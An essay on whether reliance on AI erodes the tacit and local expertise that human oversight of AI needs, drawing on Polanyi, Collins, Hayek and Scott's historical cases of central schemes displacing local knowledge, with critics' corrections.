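# Will AI-mediated knowledge erode the tacit and local expertise that human oversight depends on?

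## What are tacit and local knowledge, and why might AI oversight depend on them?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. People gain it mainly by practice and by working beside others who have it, and much skilled work depends on it. For example, a lawyer might have drafted supply contracts for ten years, then spent the last two reviewing drafts that an AI system writes. The drafts are good, but one day a draft arrives with no clause on what happens if a competitor buys the supplier. Nothing on the page is wrong, so a lawyer who notices the gap may do so because the contract seems thin for a deal of this kind. After two years of reviewing drafts, this lawyer may have lost that sense, and may be unable to tell whether it is gone.

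In many trades, the worry is that if AI systems do the work that used to make people skilled, people may lose the ability to judge and correct those systems just as they come to rely on them.

### Knowing more than one can say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may be unable to explain how, or may explain it wrongly. Polanyi distinguished "focal" awareness of a whole, such as a face or a tennis stroke, from "subsidiary" awareness of the many particulars a person relies on to attend to it. Nobody can focus on a particular and rely on it in this way at the same moment, which is why a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person cannot say which particulars they are relying on.

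Polanyi accepted that motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill and that this helps in training. But the learner still has to find the knack of combining them, and a teacher's instructions always leave something the pupil must work out alone. Although medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, a student can't use the list until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, a checklist of contract clauses names the usual parts, but the lawyer must judge whether a particular deal needs something that isn't on the list.

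The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, splits the idea into three kinds.

- **Relational** tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what scientists had to learn from one another to build a new laser, the subject of Collins's first paper in 1974, was of this kind.
- **Bodily** (or "somatic") tacit knowledge is what the body can do without its owner being able to describe it, such as balancing on a bicycle.
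- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by taking part in the group's life. Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's example of riding the bicycle in traffic, which takes a grasp of unspoken conventions that vary from place to place.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and bodily kinds, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee". The lawyer's skill is probably a mixture. Knowing that one client hates arbitration is relational, since a colleague could have mentioned it. Knowing what the trade regards as a normal risk for a supplier to bear looks collective. Collins adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person learning them, so an expert will struggle to say how much of a skill could be written down. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, disputes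 the collective kind, objecting that the evidence for it shows only people interacting, and nothing further that the group possesses. This dispute matters less for oversight than it might seem, because on both accounts people learn such conventions by dealing with other people.

### Local knowledge and metis

Local knowledge is knowledge of particular places, people, machines or cases, held by the people who deal with them. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which considers who should plan an economy. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it would still lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, and an estate agent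 who knows almost nothing except temporary opportunities. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", who learns from prices what matters about the rest of the economy.

In *Seeing Like a State*, a study of state schemes that failed after planners overrode local practice, the political scientist James C. Scott uses the Greek word metis for practical knowledge that comes from experience and fits local conditions. He contrasts it with techne, knowledge that can be taught in explicit steps and holds everywhere, as geometry does. Metis suits situations that are "broadly similar but never precisely identical". Scott's example is the harbour pilot. Near a major port, a captain who can navigate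 any ocean hands over the ship to someone who knows that port's sandbars, currents and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be useless in another harbour. Such work has rules of thumb, but the skill lies in knowing which one applies and when to drop them all. Scott considered the phrase "local knowledge" but found it too static for something that changes all the time.

The pilot has tacit knowledge, local knowledge and metis, but these are different things. "Tacit" describes how much of the knowledge its holder can put into words, "local" describes where it applies and who has it, and metis is skill in acting on such knowledge as conditions change. The shipper could tell anyone which steamer has room next week, so that knowledge is local but not tacit, while knowing how to balance on a bicycle is tacit and works in every town. The distinction matters in practice for AI because a lawyer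 can type a local fact into a prompt but can't type in a feel for contracts, though a model might acquire something like it from enough examples.

Codification means turning practical knowledge into written rules, data or software. Scott retells a story from medical training about a physician, around 1900, who diagnosed early syphilis with remarkable success but could not say how. Two colleagues watched the examinations for weeks until they and the physician worked out that the clue was a slight tremor of the patient's eyes. After that, any doctor could look for it. In this second-hand story, codification spread one person's skill further than apprenticeship could have, but it depended on a practitioner who had seen enough patients to develop the skill. When a language model learns drafting from a large stock of old contracts, that is codification too, though an odd form of it because nobody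 has to state the rules.

### Losing a skill, never gaining one, and overseeing a machine

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) also defines it as a fall in the level of skill a task requires. A task can come to require less skill without the person doing it losing any.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with presenting it as a risk of AI use alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", which means learning a distorted skill from wrong machine output. A lawyer with ten years of drafting experience can deskill, but a colleague who qualified last year and has only reviewed AI drafts has little drafting skill to lose and risks never-skilling instead.

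Seniority does not determine which danger applies. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, argues for judging these failures by task rather than by cohort. That seems right, because an experienced clinician can still meet a condition they have hardly ever seen.

Human oversight is people's ability to notice that an AI system is wrong, understand why, and correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. The paper sets out three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed: people can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. To intervene, people need enough understanding to see that something needs doing and the power to do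 it. A lawyer might spot a missing clause, for example, but have no authority to delay the signing.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not specify how to keep those people competent once AI does the routine work, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

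### The argument in four steps

The worry is a chain of four claims.

1. AI takes over practice, meaning the drafting, diagnosing and debugging that people used to do themselves.
2. Practice is what makes expertise, and what maintains it.
3. Expertise is what makes oversight work.
4. Nothing else can do that job.

If all four hold, widespread use of AI erodes the human ability to correct it. Gan and Gan come closest to stating the whole argument. They describe an organisation that maintains an important software service. An automated checker examines each change, and because it works well, staff do less diagnosis themselves. Then the checker goes down, or the software changes so that the checker no longer covers part of the work. Company policy is for experienced staff to review the changes instead, but nobody has established that they still can. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)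 extends the worry to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It invokes the "irony of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators ready for emergencies.

The argument fails if any one of its steps is wrong, and a sceptic could first question how much practice AI takes away. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* places clinical tasks on a spectrum from human work to full automation and locates most current medical AI at the assisting end. It also lists documentation, billing and scheduling as tasks that AI can take over, which gives a surgeon more time for surgery. Reviewing may be practice too, since a lawyer who reviews drafts still reads contracts all day. The counterargument is that reading a finished draft and writing one exercise different abilities, and that the abilities exercised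 only by writing are at risk. In Gan and Gan's model, managers who foresee the loss of skill may still cut practice, because a good checker makes extra human skill less valuable when the checker works.

AI drafting would erode expertise only if that expertise depends on practice with real work. *Ontological deskilling* offers one account of how this happens to physicians, who lose occasions for repetition, correction and consolidation, and whose perception and judgement become less robust. According to Gan and Gan, future capacity to check equals the current capacity that survives plus whatever new practice and training has taken effect. A sceptic could argue that simulations, exercises and regular spells of unaided work might supply the practice that routine production used to, and that preserving a skill need not mean preserving every task through which people once learned it. Scott, who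 is sympathetic to craft, notes that many apprenticeships ran longer than the training required because they supplied masters with cheap labour. But a simulator contains only the cases its designers thought of, and a missing contract clause matters most in a deal nobody anticipated.

There are two objections to the claim that oversight depends on expertise. The first is that oversight can fail even when expertise is intact. A reviewer may have lost track of the current situation, or may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against good contrary evidence. Gan and Gan distinguish both problems from decayed competence, and more practice at drafting may not fix either. The second is that oversight might succeed without the old expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists two kinds of people who usually fill the role: experts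 in the relevant field, and specialists in detecting AI failures who need not be experts in that field. Gaube and colleagues also include developers who monitor a system's aggregate behaviour for drift. Supervising AI may even produce its own metis, as computer hacking did in Scott's account. It is less clear whether that would help the lawyer, because someone who knows that models tend to leave things out still has to know what this contract should contain.

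The fourth claim matters most, because if it is false, the other three can be true and do little harm. Some work can be checked without a specialist. Gan and Gan accept simple tests and observable outcomes as evidence that is available without expertise. For example, a user can see that a program has crashed. But the gap in the contract may show up only years later in a dispute, so waiting for the outcome is a poor check there. The remaining option is to have another machine check the work, and theorists of tacit knowledge disagree about whether one could. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that experts at the frontier of a science judge what to take seriously using tacit knowledge they gain mostly by talking within closed groups. Language models miss this knowledge because they learn from what people have written. Better reasoning alone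 would not give models access to these conversations, but recording them might, at least in part. Collins and Thorne say only that models "cannot or do not currently" reach such discussion.

In contrast, Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns the structure that causes and explains a performance, which is not quite what Polanyi or Collins had in mind, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. A sceptic does not need to win that dispute, because a machine checker has to catch the errors that matter, by whatever route. Scott likewise concedes that tests or measurements could confirm virtually all of the practised human judgements he describes, such as a doctor recognising diphtheria by its smell or a sea captain sensing from below decks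 that the wind has shifted. But tests are slower, and an experienced doctor decides which ones to order.

### Expertise that survives but becomes uniform

AI could also weaken oversight without anyone losing skill, by making experts more alike. Scott describes metis as "plastic, local, and divergent", with each practitioner having their own angle. If lawyers everywhere learn and work with the same few models, they may come to look for, and miss, the same things. Correlated error is the tendency of several judges, human or machine, to be wrong about the same cases. A second opinion is valuable largely because the second lawyer might see what the first did not, so adding reviewers, however skilled, gives little extra protection if they all share a blind spot.

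A sceptic can argue that lawyers who use the same tool won't all end up working the same way, since they have different clients and bring different facts to it. The sceptic can also argue that working the same way isn't bad. Standard knowledge lets people learn skills that a guild would have kept from them, and Scott quotes older sailors of the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, who say that with charts and compasses anyone can steer. If the common practice is better than what most people did before, the average client gains. The harm falls on unusual cases, where the common practice is wrong and fewer people are left who would have done it differently.

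## What happened when central schemes displaced local practical knowledge?

Governments and firms have often replaced local practice with arrangements that a central office could record and direct. Scott's 1998 book on such schemes centres on legibility, the degree to which a central authority can record, measure and compare what it governs. Land is legible when an official who has never seen it can work out from a register who owes what. People in Ireland used to describe a small holding as a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows". A family could judge from this description, but not from the acreage alone, whether it could live there. A tax office, however, could not add up such descriptions.

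Legibility has its uses, and Scott compares it to the modern beehive. In old straw hives the comb grew in a different pattern each time, and taking the honey often destroyed the colony. A modern hive has removable frames and a screen that keeps the queen from laying eggs among the honey, so a beekeeper can take some honey and leave enough for the winter. In the same way, a state that can count its people can run public-health campaigns and get relief to the poor. In Scott's view, a full disaster requires legibility together with planners who have an uncritical faith in scientific design, a state willing to impose the design by force, and a population too weak to resist. Stalin's collective farms met all of these conditions, but American factories did not, because they had no dictator to impose the design.

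### German forests, from about 1765

Rulers in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber, and in the late eighteenth century their officials feared wood was running short. The older method was to divide a forest into one plot for each year the trees took to grow, and to cut one plot a year. But plots of equal size did not hold equal amounts of timber, so the income was hard to predict.

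Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more exact measurement of the forest. Assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and marked every tree with a nail whose colour showed which of five sizes the tree was. Each assistant started with a known number of nails of each colour, so subtracting the leftovers gave a count of the trees in each size. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size would contain and checked the answer against real trees. With the resulting tables, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest from an office.

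After measuring the forest, the foresters changed it to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They usually chose Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and sells well. According to Scott, wood supplies recovered, forest land earned more, and crews with little experience could do the work by following written rules.

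The tables had no column for the other things people took from a forest, such as leaves for fodder, bark for tanning and sap for resin. Much of the knowledge about these uses was local but not tacit. A popular seventeenth-century encyclopedia listed uses of elm from water pumps to healing broken bones, so officials could have looked them up. The officials ignored such uses because they brought the ruler no revenue. The peasants felt the harm early, losing their grazing, food, raw materials and medicines.

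Damage to the timber itself took far longer to appear, because it came through the soil. In a mixed forest, dead wood, fallen leaves, insects, fungi and animals help build soil. The first spruces grew extremely well in soil that the old forest had enriched over a long period, but foresters were removing the dead wood and litter from which new soil would have formed. A crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, so the trouble became obvious only after foresters had planted a second crop, about a century after the start. According to a passage that Scott quotes, the loss was 20 to 30 per cent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Trees of one species and one age were also more vulnerable to storms and spruce pests.

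A careful forester who compared the first crop's harvest with the tables would have judged the method a success. The soil was deteriorating, but nobody was measuring it, so better timber records would not have helped. Yields fell only after the people who had planted the first crop had died.

Later German foresters tried to repair the damage. They put up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees that owls and woodpeckers had used, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies whose nests local schoolchildren looked after. But they kept planting a single species of conifer, and the results were mixed. They also had no older expert to consult, because neither peasants nor foresters had understood how a mixed forest feeds its soil. Scott notes that scientists still do not fully understand it. Forestry is therefore an awkward example of lost expertise, since part of what disappeared was a natural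 process that had worked without anyone knowing how.

### How well the forestry story holds up

Historians support the general outline but correct the idea that a central plan was imposed on a natural forest. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, agree that modern forestry developed together with the modern state. They add that a central authority ran Germany's forests only under the Nazis and in communist East Germany, and that otherwise the separate German states ran them.

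People managed the old forest too; it was not wild. Farmer (2013), reviewing Radkau's *Wood*, describes a "low forest" in which animals grazed among trees that people repeatedly cut back for firewood and charcoal. User rights, wood courts and local hierarchies governed who could take what. Scott calls the forest "old-growth", which obscures this arrangement. Correcting the description helps the argument about local knowledge, because the old forest already had its own managers.

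Scott reports the wood shortage as a fact, but Radkau (1996), in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, treats the significance of the many alarms about "wood famine" as an open question in the field. Farmer reports that Radkau regards the famine as an institutional crisis, not an ecological one. Foresters had reason to exaggerate it. Hölzl and Oosthoek observe that histories written from within the profession often present scientific forestry as the necessary outcome of over-exploitation. But they also find that the German states were early to reverse the decline in forest cover, so the new forestry may have brought a real gain.

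Grewe (2011) finds that farming people often resisted the new regime, and that in many places foresters could enforce it only after industrialisation had begun. The hundred years between planting and decline therefore started later than the 1760s in some places.

Foresters were also often less rigid than their models. Varied terrain and quarrels with local people soon forced them to modify their plans for maximum timber. By the early twentieth century, forestry journals in Sweden and the United States covered water, wildlife and local growing conditions as well as timber. In 1906 the Swedish botanist Henrik Hesselman urged foresters to prefer the species best suited to each region's climate. Because these writers worked in other countries more than a century after the first German tables, they are stronger evidence that the profession learned over time than that its founders had been careful.

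Pretzsch recounts in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests* that the founders of German forestry, Hartig and von Cotta, concentrated on a sustained supply of timber. In 1867 another forester, von Hagen, called attention to diversity and to the protective functions of forests, but the rules continued to omit both.

Scott's weakest claim in the chapter is that the word *Waldsterben*, or "forest death", entered German to describe the worst results of the simplified forest. Bate, in *Great Forest Rescue*, dates the national alarm to the early 1980s, when newspapers announced that the German forest was on its deathbed. That scare was mainly about air pollution, so the word is poor evidence against spruce plantations. *Deutsche Umweltgeschichte*, a survey of German environmental history, points to several critical studies of the scare, one of them in a book on false ecological alarms.

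Scott's claim that diverse forests are more resilient also needs a qualification. Axer (2025), in *Integrating remote sensing and site-specific data*, finds that Norway spruce stands face some of the highest projected drought stress, but so do stands of beech, a native broadleaf. Scots pine appears fairly safe, even though pine-dominated stands are the least diverse. Mixing species therefore protects against some dangers but does little about others. Axer still cites the ongoing conversion of pure pine stands into mixed ones as an example of how to make forests more resilient.

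These corrections do not change the sequence, in which simplified forests produced a profitable first crop and later declined. The economist DeLong criticises the book for failing to acknowledge earlier thinkers with similar ideas, but he retells this account without objection. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent deserves more caution, because it describes repeated crops of pure spruce and not German forestry as a whole.

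### Soviet collective farms, 1930–34

After the revolution of 1917, Russian peasants seized some 248 million acres from landlords, the church and the crown, and hid much of it from the tax collector. The census of that year underestimated the country's arable land by about 15 per cent. Villages kept good records of who farmed which strip and when the animals could graze, but did not show them to officials. This secrecy helped protect them from taxation, and the state responded by seizing grain by force.

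Stalin's government tried to end this annual struggle by merging household farms into large collective ones, and sent 25,000 party members from the towns to impose the change. The planners measured land sown and grain delivered, and they laid out farms to suit those measures. In one western district they divided 80,000 hectares into thirty-two equal squares on a map, ignoring villages, rivers, hills and swamps. American experts had shown the same confidence in December 1928, when they spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a giant Soviet wheat farm. The farm, near Rostov-on-Don, grew a great deal of wheat in its early years but failed economically.

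The households had known which land could grow crops and which had to stay as pasture. Officials who lacked that knowledge ordered one collective to plough the meadows that fed its livestock and another to extend its hay fields over quicksand.

In this case the harm was immediate. More than half the country's livestock was slaughtered, and famine followed, which Scott dates to 1933–34 and most historians to 1932–33. Scott reports death estimates ranging from 3 or 4 million to more than 20 million. People starved because officials took their food, confiscating about 63 per cent of the 1931 harvest, so most of this harm should not be attributed to lost knowledge.

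Lost knowledge better explains the slow damage. For half a century, yields of many crops stayed level or fell below those of the 1920s. Scott names three causes: unfree workers who deliberately worked slowly, a central administration that could not respond to local conditions, and officials with little reason to listen. Only the second is directly about knowledge, though the third helps explain why nobody supplied that knowledge.

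Collective farms managed reasonably well with wheat, rye and other grains, which need little attention between sowing and harvest. They did badly with fruit, vegetables, eggs and milk, most of which came from households' tiny private plots. Raspberries, for instance, need the right soil, yearly pruning and several pickings by hand, and they can spoil within hours. This pattern is consistent with collectivization doing most harm where work depends on close local judgement. But households also kept what they grew on their own plots, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to skill and how much to motive.

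The private plots show that the same households could still repair the damage, with help from barter and illegal markets. These repairs kept the system going for about sixty years. Officials had less reason to change it because it worked by their own measure, supplying the state with enough grain to feed rapid industrialisation.

### Planned villages in Tanzania, 1973–76

Tanzania's government moved at least 5 million people into planned villages in the 1970s. At independence, about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads, and President Julius Nyerere wanted to bring them schools, clinics and clean water. He first insisted that the villages be voluntary, but in December 1973 he made the move compulsory. Soldiers and militia provided the transport, and officials burned many of the old houses to stop people going back.

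Officials reported the number of villages founded, people moved and wells drilled. They counted a few truckloads of angry peasants, left beside some surveyors' stakes, as one village. Houses stood in straight lines along a main road to make inspection easier. In some places a family had to take down its house and rebuild it fifty feet away to fit the surveyor's line. Agricultural officers also wanted each field planted with a single crop in neat rows, which made the harvest easy to estimate.

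Before the scheme, farmers grew coffee among bananas and beans, and many moved with the seasons to suit land they knew well. About 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unfit for permanent farming, and people had to walk long distances to fields where crops would grow.

The best evidence that farmers knew better comes from an earlier British scheme in the Shire Valley of neighbouring Malawi. Colonial officers told farmers to build earth ridges against erosion, and the farmers resisted. Later research showed that ridges on the valley's sandy soil tended to cause larger gullies in the rainy season and dried out in the dry season, which encouraged white ants to attack the roots. Scott offers no such test of the farmers' methods for most of the Tanzanian villages.

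The damage in Tanzania took a season or two to show. The country imported large amounts of food from 1973 to 1975, and Scott blames the campaign. But the campaign can hardly explain the 1973 imports, since the general order came only that December. There was also a drought in those years. Scott, who admits to being an amateur on Africa, relied heavily on a student's research for this chapter, so its details are less authoritative than its general account of the campaign.

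Because the failure came so soon, the people who knew the old methods were still alive and farming. Some fled the new villages as soon as they could. Others neglected the communal fields for their own plots, and many villages eventually divided the communal land among households. But the government had already destroyed an organization that might have led the recovery. The Ruvuma Development Association united fifteen villages that had set up communal farming on their own, which was what Nyerere said he wanted. Its members objected to an order to grow tobacco, and in 1968 the ruling party banned the association.

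### Taylor's factory and the automatic machine tool

The American engineer Frederick Taylor, whose *Principles of Scientific Management* appeared in 1911, took workers' knowledge more seriously than the foresters took the peasants'. He set out to have managers codify it by gathering everything that workmen knew and reducing it to "rules, laws, formulae". Managers would time each task, break the job into small steps and do the planning themselves, and each worker would carry out one step as instructed.

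Displacing local practical knowledge was often profitable. Scott does not deny that the early Ford plants were remarkably efficient, but, drawing on the economist Stephen Marglin, he argues that employers also wanted control. A factory owner could fix the hours and watch the raw material, which weavers working at home had handled unseen and at their own pace. A method that gave the owner more control might therefore raise profits even if it produced no more cloth.

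Numerically controlled machine tools, which American engineers developed after the Second World War, took the programme further. The machines cut metal by following coded instructions, and some of their backers hoped to stop depending on skilled machinists. One operator told the historian David Noble, who studied the machines, that "all you can do automatically is produce scrap". Metal varies from batch to batch, tools wear down and temperatures change, and machinists had been correcting for all of this as they worked. When the code left no room for corrections, the machines turned out bad parts.

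Scrap is visible the day a machine makes it, and if the firm has kept the worker who can prevent it, that person is nearby. Workers also developed new local knowledge of the machines. Ken Kusterer, who studied machine operators in supposedly unskilled jobs, found that they had to learn how each machine behaved, and some of the machines had been running three shifts a day for twenty years. No formula could have given a newcomer that skill immediately.

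Scott goes too far when he writes of the "ultimate failure" of numerical control. Computer-controlled machine tools are now standard in manufacturing, and sensors make some of the corrections that once needed a machinist. The early plan to do without skilled people did fail. But this is the only one of the four cases in which engineers later built part of the missing knowledge into the system.

### How a scheme can succeed first and fail later

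Workers can slow down a factory without striking by following every rule to the letter. Scott uses this tactic, the work-to-rule, to argue that a formal system runs only because people constantly do things its rules leave out. The four schemes went wrong by removing some of these informal practices.

In each case a central office measured something it needed, such as timber, grain, settled villages or machined parts. Measuring did little harm until officials rearranged the work to fit the measure and removed the dead wood, the pasture, the mixed crops or the machinist's freedom to adjust. For a while output could hold up or even rise, because the new arrangement drew on reserves the old one had built up. This early success gave planners a reason to extend the scheme and overrule anyone who still worked in the old way. Output fell once the reserves ran out or conditions changed in a way the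 planners had not allowed for. Repair then depended on whether anyone still knew what had been removed and had the authority to put it back.

How long failure is delayed depends largely on the size of the reserve. A machine tool has almost none, so it fails the same day. A farming family that has just moved to dry land may have one season's food. The soil under the first German spruces lasted for most of a century, and in that time a practice can die out completely while every recorded figure looks good. Early failure hurts more at the time, but it comes while people who know the old practice are still there.

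The collective farms are a partial exception. Officials measured the grain the farms produced for the state, which never collapsed badly enough to make them give up, and the losses fell on people and crops they did not measure. Such a scheme can do damage for decades without its managers finding out that they were wrong.

### What kept such knowledge alive

During fieldwork in a Malaysian village, Scott lived beside a well-known mango tree. Large red ants were destroying its fruit. Mat Isa, the elderly head of the household, began leaving dried fronds of nipah palm at the foot of the tree and checking them from time to time. He knew that the small black ants nesting at the back of the compound were enemies of the red ones. He also knew that nipah leaves curl into tight tubes as they dry, and that a black ant queen would lay eggs inside. After several weeks, when masses of eggs were about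 to hatch, he placed the fronds against the tree. The black ants won a week-long battle for the ground around it. They had no interest in fruit still on the branch, so the mangoes survived.

Scott identifies three conditions that such knowledge needs. The people involved must share an interest in the result, and here everyone nearby wanted mangoes. They need observations accumulated over many years. Mat Isa said people remembered something like this working once or twice before, so the method depended on neighbours who had lived there long enough to have seen a rare event and who still talked to one another. They must also keep experimenting. Several neighbours doubted the plan would work, and they and their children came to watch.

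Similar conditions existed at the *veillée*, a winter evening gathering where farm families in nineteenth-century France shelled nuts and exchanged gossip and farming news. Every family lived with the consequences of its own decisions. Malaysia's government farm advisers, by contrast, had mostly grown up in towns and dealt with rice, fertiliser and loans. Scott judged that they knew nothing about ants and would not have thought to ask about them.

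A single anecdote about a success can't show how often village remedies fail, but it does suggest that knowledge of them can disappear without any planner suppressing it. Scott has no doubt that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if he had found one at the local shop. The mangoes would have been just as safe that year, but the children would not have seen how black ants can protect them.

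## Does the lesson of those schemes carry over to AI assistance?

Scott set out to explain why certain schemes failed, so the cases in his book show how replacing local practice can go wrong, but not how often it does. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1999, thought readers would easily miss this because people like stories where book learning fails.

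### Textbook knowledge that worked

Seabright's counterexample is a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple with no winemaking experience, bought the land and consulted two professors, one an authority on winemaking and the other on vineyard geology. The professors said the site had an ideal microclimate and, with the right vines and fanatical attention to detail, could produce wine to match the great wines of Bordeaux. When the couple declared their first vintage, in 1978, the French guide Gault Millau compared it to Château Lafite. Seabright found that nobody who heard the start of this story expected it to end well, although people readily trust textbook knowledge when a child is ill or when they fly.

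The vineyard is a single anecdote, and Seabright picked it because it succeeded. It also doesn't clearly count against local knowledge, because the professors gave advice about one particular site, whereas the German forestry tables assumed a standard tree.

The evidence from medicine is stronger. In many poor countries, folk tradition considered a dirty, rusting sickle good enough for cutting the umbilical cord. Seabright credits almost all of the dramatic fall in infant mortality in modern times to hygiene and public-health measures that displaced folk practice. Just before the Second World War, Italy's infant mortality was as high as Uganda's was when he wrote.

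Scott's own account of smallpox supports Seabright here. By the sixteenth century, people in India, China, the Middle East and Europe protected themselves by variolation, scratching matter from a mild case of smallpox into the skin or inhaling it. Nobody could explain why it worked. According to Scott, variolation killed 1 to 3 per cent of recipients, while an epidemic killed one or two people in six. Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1798, made from cowpox, killed about one in a thousand, making it ten to thirty times safer than variolation. Jenner got the idea from a girl who said that having had cowpox protected her. The codified method began with local knowledge, but once it had spread, patients no longer needed anyone who knew how to variolate.

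Farming is a more mixed case. Seabright accepts that scientific agriculture has caused serious environmental problems, but he notes that the share of people in grinding poverty had almost certainly never been lower. He thinks Scott can group modern farming with Soviet collectivization only by using "failure" in two senses. A plan can fail by delivering less than its keenest supporters hoped, as nearly all plans do, or it can fail so badly that the world would have been better off without it. Collectivization failed in the second sense, but scientific farming did not.

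DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott opened with German forests instead of English farming. About a century earlier, systematic experiments in England had taught farmers which crop rotations and soil nutrients gave the best yields the land could sustain. Those experimenters were also codifying practice, but they considered what the soil could support, which the German foresters' tables left out.

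Scott anticipated part of this criticism. In his introduction he denies making a blanket case against planning, and he admits that practical knowledge often goes together with monopoly and exclusion. Seabright noticed these qualifications but thought that Scott kept forgetting them. That seems a fair complaint about Scott's choice of cases, but it doesn't undermine his account of each scheme. Replacing practice with codified knowledge through AI might therefore fail as the spruce plantation did, or succeed as the vaccine did.

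### When losing a skill does no harm

Scott himself lists skills that people were glad to lose. Once matches are cheap, nobody needs to light a fire with flint and tinder. Scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river is an art, but people who can afford a washing machine give it up. Few people missed darning once machine-made stockings arrived. He adds that religious fraternities, and men in general, have often kept skills to themselves, as guilds did, so the Bugis sailors' remark about charts and compasses is partly about who used to be allowed to steer.

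In the household examples, people can judge the replacement without having the old skill. Anyone can see whether a match lights or a shirt is still dirty, even if they have never used a washboard. A compass is harder to check. Nearby iron can pull the needle off north, and a sailor who can only read the dial has no independent reason to suspect it, unlike the older Bugis captains, who can feel a change in the swell. So a lost skill matters for oversight when people needed it to tell whether its replacement was working. The lawyer reviewing a contract with a missing clause is closer to the sailor's situation than to the household examples.

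People also gain skills from new technology. DeLong finds metis throughout modern business, from the flick of the wrist that makes a supermarket scanner read a bar code to the feel for a Boeing 747 that pilots get in a simulator. He points out that earlier generations of large companies created the factory skills whose loss Scott regrets. By the same reasoning, people who work with AI will develop a practical sense of how it behaves. DeLong's examples don't show whether that sense would be enough to catch a bad contract, because using a scanner or a simulator doesn't involve judging work that the user could not have done.

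### Do markets repeat the planners' mistakes?

DeLong's main complaint is that Scott rebuilt the case against central planning that Ludwig von Mises, Hayek and other Austrian-school economists had made before and during the Second World War. Scott's index has six references to Hayek, but DeLong found no mention of Mises or of Hayek's 1945 essay on the use of knowledge.

Hayek sees the market as the remedy, while Scott insists that large companies flatten local variety as governments do, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". This disagreement matters for AI because companies build most AI systems and sell them to willing customers. If only coercive planners destroy useful local knowledge, Scott's lesson hardly applies to AI.

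DeLong calls Scott's claim about markets "at best undemonstrated". Scott's examples include the tasteless tomato that growers developed for machine picking, but DeLong replies that shoppers bought it because it was cheap. He also argues that companies that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail and lose their place to competitors that value their workers' skill.

This answer works well where mistakes show up quickly and are expensive for whoever made them, as when a machine shop turns out scrap. It is weaker for the skill of checking AI. A law firm whose staff draft some contracts by hand pays for their time every month. It gains only if the AI makes an error that its own lawyers catch and a competitor's lawyers miss, and that error may not come to light until a dispute years later. By then clients may have moved to the cheaper firm. Competition works against losses that customers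 can see, but these can take time to appear, and the German foresters' customers were very happy with the first crop.

### Scott's four conditions, applied to AI

AI adoption meets some of Scott's conditions for a full disaster (simplification, ideology, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society) better than others.

AI assistance clearly involves simplification. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarises many facts about production, and an official category summarises a population. Both discard detail so that strangers can coordinate. A language model does something similar to an enormous body of text. Törnberg et al. (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the state*, argue that governments which adopt AI will come to see their subjects through patterns instead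 of variables, associations instead of rules, and sensors instead of surveys. In a census, everyone answers the same few questions. A neural network might instead sort people by regularities in their payments or movements that no official defined. Törnberg et al. propose this as a research agenda and do not claim to have measured the effects.

What a language model leaves out is harder to identify than what the old schemes left out. A peasant who saw the forestry tables could have pointed out that they had no column for bark. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observes that nobody can say exactly which features a language model filters out of its input, which makes it hard to compensate for what is missing.

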